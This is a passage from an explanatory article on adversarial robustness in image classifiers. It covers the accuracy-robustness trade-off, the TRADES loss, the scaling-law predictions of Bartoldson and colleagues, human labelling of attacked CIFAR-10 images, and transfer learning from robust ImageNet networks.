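The RobustBench leaderboard ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a very large Wide ResNet in first place on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained this network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is about six points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' main network at the same perturbation budget, and it is also much more robust.

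The remaining loss in clean accuracy is probably between one and six points when the standard and robust networks have the same size and training images. A standard Wide ResNet tested by Salvatore and colleagues had 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was only one point higher than that of the leading robust network, but it is a much smaller network. A standard network with the leader's size and training images would probably do better, and the best standard networks reach almost 100%.

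### Why accuracy falls

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem may explain part of the loss in accuracy: some features that predict the label are too fragile to use under attack. A loss from this source would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. It would also grow with the budget, as the measured loss does, because larger alterations make more features unusable. But the photographs contain the same features for every network, and ResNet-18 still loses twice as much accuracy as WRN-50-4 at a budget of 3, so some of the loss must come from the network's limited capacity or from how it learns.

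Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attributed the loss to too little data. A small regression problem shows how adding correctly labelled images can make a network worse. Suppose the correct answer is always *x₁*, and a learner predicts *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* with the smallest weights that fit its examples. The two inputs are unrelated and have means of zero; *x₁* has a variance of 1 and *x₂* a variance of 25.

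With no examples, both weights are zero and the mean squared error is 1. Suppose the first example is correct, with both inputs 1 and the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½, and the error rises to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 25 = 6.5. With a second correct example, whose inputs are 0 and 1 and whose answer is 0, the weights must be 1 and 0, and the error falls to 0. Attacked training images could do similar harm when there are too few of them to determine the right function.

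This explanation predicts that the drop in accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Progress on CIFAR-10 is consistent with that. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on synthetic images alone, and it reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy. But networks and training methods also improved over the same years, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how much of the gain came from data.

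In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods. They found that differently labelled images in common datasets are more than twice as far apart as an attack is usually allowed to move an image. If any two such images differ by at least 40/255 in some pixel value, then an image altered by an attack of 8/255 is still within 8/255 of the original and at least 32/255 from every image with another label. A rule that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour in the dataset would therefore label all these images correctly, attacked or not.

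That proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the images in the dataset, but not that a network can learn one that works on new photographs, because the rule is built using the label of every image it is tested on. The improved Swin recipe is better evidence that the training method matters, because it raised both accuracies without extra training photographs.

### The exchange written into TRADES

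Some of the trade-off is deliberate. Many recent robust networks, including Bartoldson and colleagues', use the TRADES loss, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). In its usual form for neural networks it is

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

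Here *f*(*x*) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second measures how much the worst permitted attack changes the prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so if the network makes the same wrong prediction with and without the attack, only the first term penalizes it. The number β sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy.

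Suppose that, on a problem with two classes, one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, which an attack lowers to 0.5, so its two loss terms are 0.105 and 0.368. A second, less confident network gives the correct class 0.7, which falls to 0.6 under attack, so its terms are 0.357 and 0.022. With β = 0.1, the first network has the lower total loss, 0.14 against 0.36. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the second network has the lower loss, 0.46 against 1.95.

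The formula doesn't prove that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. A network that gave the right answer a probability near 1, and whose output didn't change under any attack, would have almost no loss at any β. The choice of β matters only because training doesn't produce such networks in practice.

### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more computation could raise robust accuracy. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generators of different quality. To the results they fitted the formula

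$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where *L* is the loss on test images, *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. (This β is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the one in TRADES.) The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. *E* is the loss that would remain if both were infinite, and both *B* and *E* depend on the quality of the images. The fitted formula also predicted the loss accurately for two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit.

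For high-quality images, the best use of ten times as much computation is to make both the network and the dataset about three times larger. Networks trained close to this balance were more efficient than earlier ones. One with 79 million weights beat the previous leader, which had 267 million, by about one point of robust accuracy using the same training computation.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as the leading network used. The researchers estimate that 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024 would need about 3,000 years to perform them.

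The prediction of slow progress is more reliable than the predicted ceiling. The 2024 network's first place in the 2026 list fits the prediction of slow progress, but this is a weak test because few groups would use that much computation on tiny pictures. The ceiling comes from extending a curve far beyond the data, using a formula that includes a constant floor. It also covers only one family of architectures and one training method. A method that learned differently could have a different floor, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures.

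### Attacked images that no longer show their class

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed the original object. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions. The three researchers then labelled the originals.

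The people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one was right and confident. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

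Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure closely matches the predicted ceiling. The match may be a coincidence, because the ceiling is for a network facing attacks designed against it, while the people labelled images designed to fool a network rather than them. Attacks on a less robust network would leave more images recognisable, and people would score higher. The human figure is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only three labellers, all from the research team.

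The invalid images are still important for explaining the loss of accuracy. If an attack within the budget turns a picture of a horse into a convincing deer, a perfectly robust network must still answer "horse", so it will probably misclassify similar real photographs of deer. This is the conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' proof, and it can arise even though the photographs in the dataset are far apart. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images, which would teach the network some wrong labels.

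### Transfer to new tasks

A network that is less accurate on ImageNet can still be a better starting point for another task. Salman and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets covering subjects such as aircraft, food and pets. In the simpler version, they froze the ImageNet network, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer. In the other, they trained all the weights.

For each dataset, they compared the best robust network with the best standard one. With frozen features, the robust network had higher average accuracy on all 12 datasets, including 95.5% against 81.3% on CIFAR-10 and 69.3% against 65.7% on the food dataset. When they trained all the weights, the robust network was more accurate on nine, usually by a percentage point or less. Robust networks were also better starting points for locating and outlining objects.

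These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of robustness. With frozen features, the widest network, WRN-50-4, had the best robust result on every dataset, but its standard version seems to be an unusually weak baseline. A budget of 0.01 raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.8% to 89.9%, while the accuracy of the other three architectures changed by less than three points. Spread evenly, that budget changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255, so some other difference in training is a more likely cause of the jump.

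ResNet-50 gives a cleaner comparison. The table shows its accuracy with frozen features on eight of the 12 datasets.

| New task | Standard | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 74.2% | 77.1% | 79.4% |
| Aircraft | 37.3% | 41.6% | 41.8% | 39.3% |
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 89.0% | 91.0% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 47.3% | 45.6% | 40.3% |
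| Food | 65.5% | 64.2% | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| Pets | 90.9% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 82.5% |
| Birds | 48.4% | 47.5% | 45.4% | 37.1% |

At a budget of 3, the robust ResNet-50 beat the standard one on only three of the 12 datasets. At a budget of 0.5 or 1, it was ahead on five. On the other seven datasets, the best robust version had a budget of 0.1 or less and beat the standard network by at most about two points.

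Salman and colleagues suspected that the best budget depends on how fine the useful details are. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide and have to be enlarged for an ImageNet network, so they contain no fine detail. To test this idea, the researchers shrank the pictures in every dataset to that size and enlarged them again. Large budgets then improved accuracy on almost every dataset. On the food pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36.5% with standard training to 46.5% at a budget of 3, whereas on the original, sharp versions it had fallen. The features that remain after adversarial training are evidently coarse, so they help with blurred pictures but are less useful for telling bird species apart.

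Salman and colleagues mention two other studies with conflicting results. Utrera and colleagues also found better transfer from robust networks that same year, but in an earlier study by Shafahi and colleagues, standard networks gave better clean accuracy on the new task.

### What each benefit cost

The next table lists each of the other claimed benefits with the accuracy lost at the perturbation budget where researchers observed it. The losses are those of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, so the networks used in the experiments may have lost somewhat more or less.

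| ℓ2 budget on ImageNet | Cost in points | Results at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | Image changes altered people's answers, but less than at 3 (Gaziv and colleagues) |
| 2 | Between 5.4 and 13.0 | Closest match to monkey IT (Guo and colleagues) |
| 3 | 13.0 | Strongest effect on people's answers (Gaziv and colleagues); people matched 99.5% of metamers to their photographs (Nanda and colleagues); highest similarity between architectures (Klabunde and colleagues) |
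| 5 | 19.7 | Strongest shape bias, with more errors on distorted pictures (Geirhos and colleagues) |

On CIFAR-10, Nanda and colleagues' robust networks shared most of their invariances when trained with a perturbation budget of 1. At that budget, the best clean accuracy among Klabunde and colleagues' networks was about eight percentage points lower than with standard training.

Most of the evidence for convergence and human likeness therefore comes from networks that lost substantial accuracy. The loss required may be smaller than the table suggests. A ResNet-50's loss more than doubles between budgets of 1 and 3, but few experiments tried budgets in that range, so a network that lost less accuracy might have done nearly as well. Wider networks also lose less, with a loss of 8.2 points for WRN-50-4 at a budget of 3. Repeating the experiments on metamers and altered images with networks that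 keep more of their accuracy would show whether they are still similar to people.
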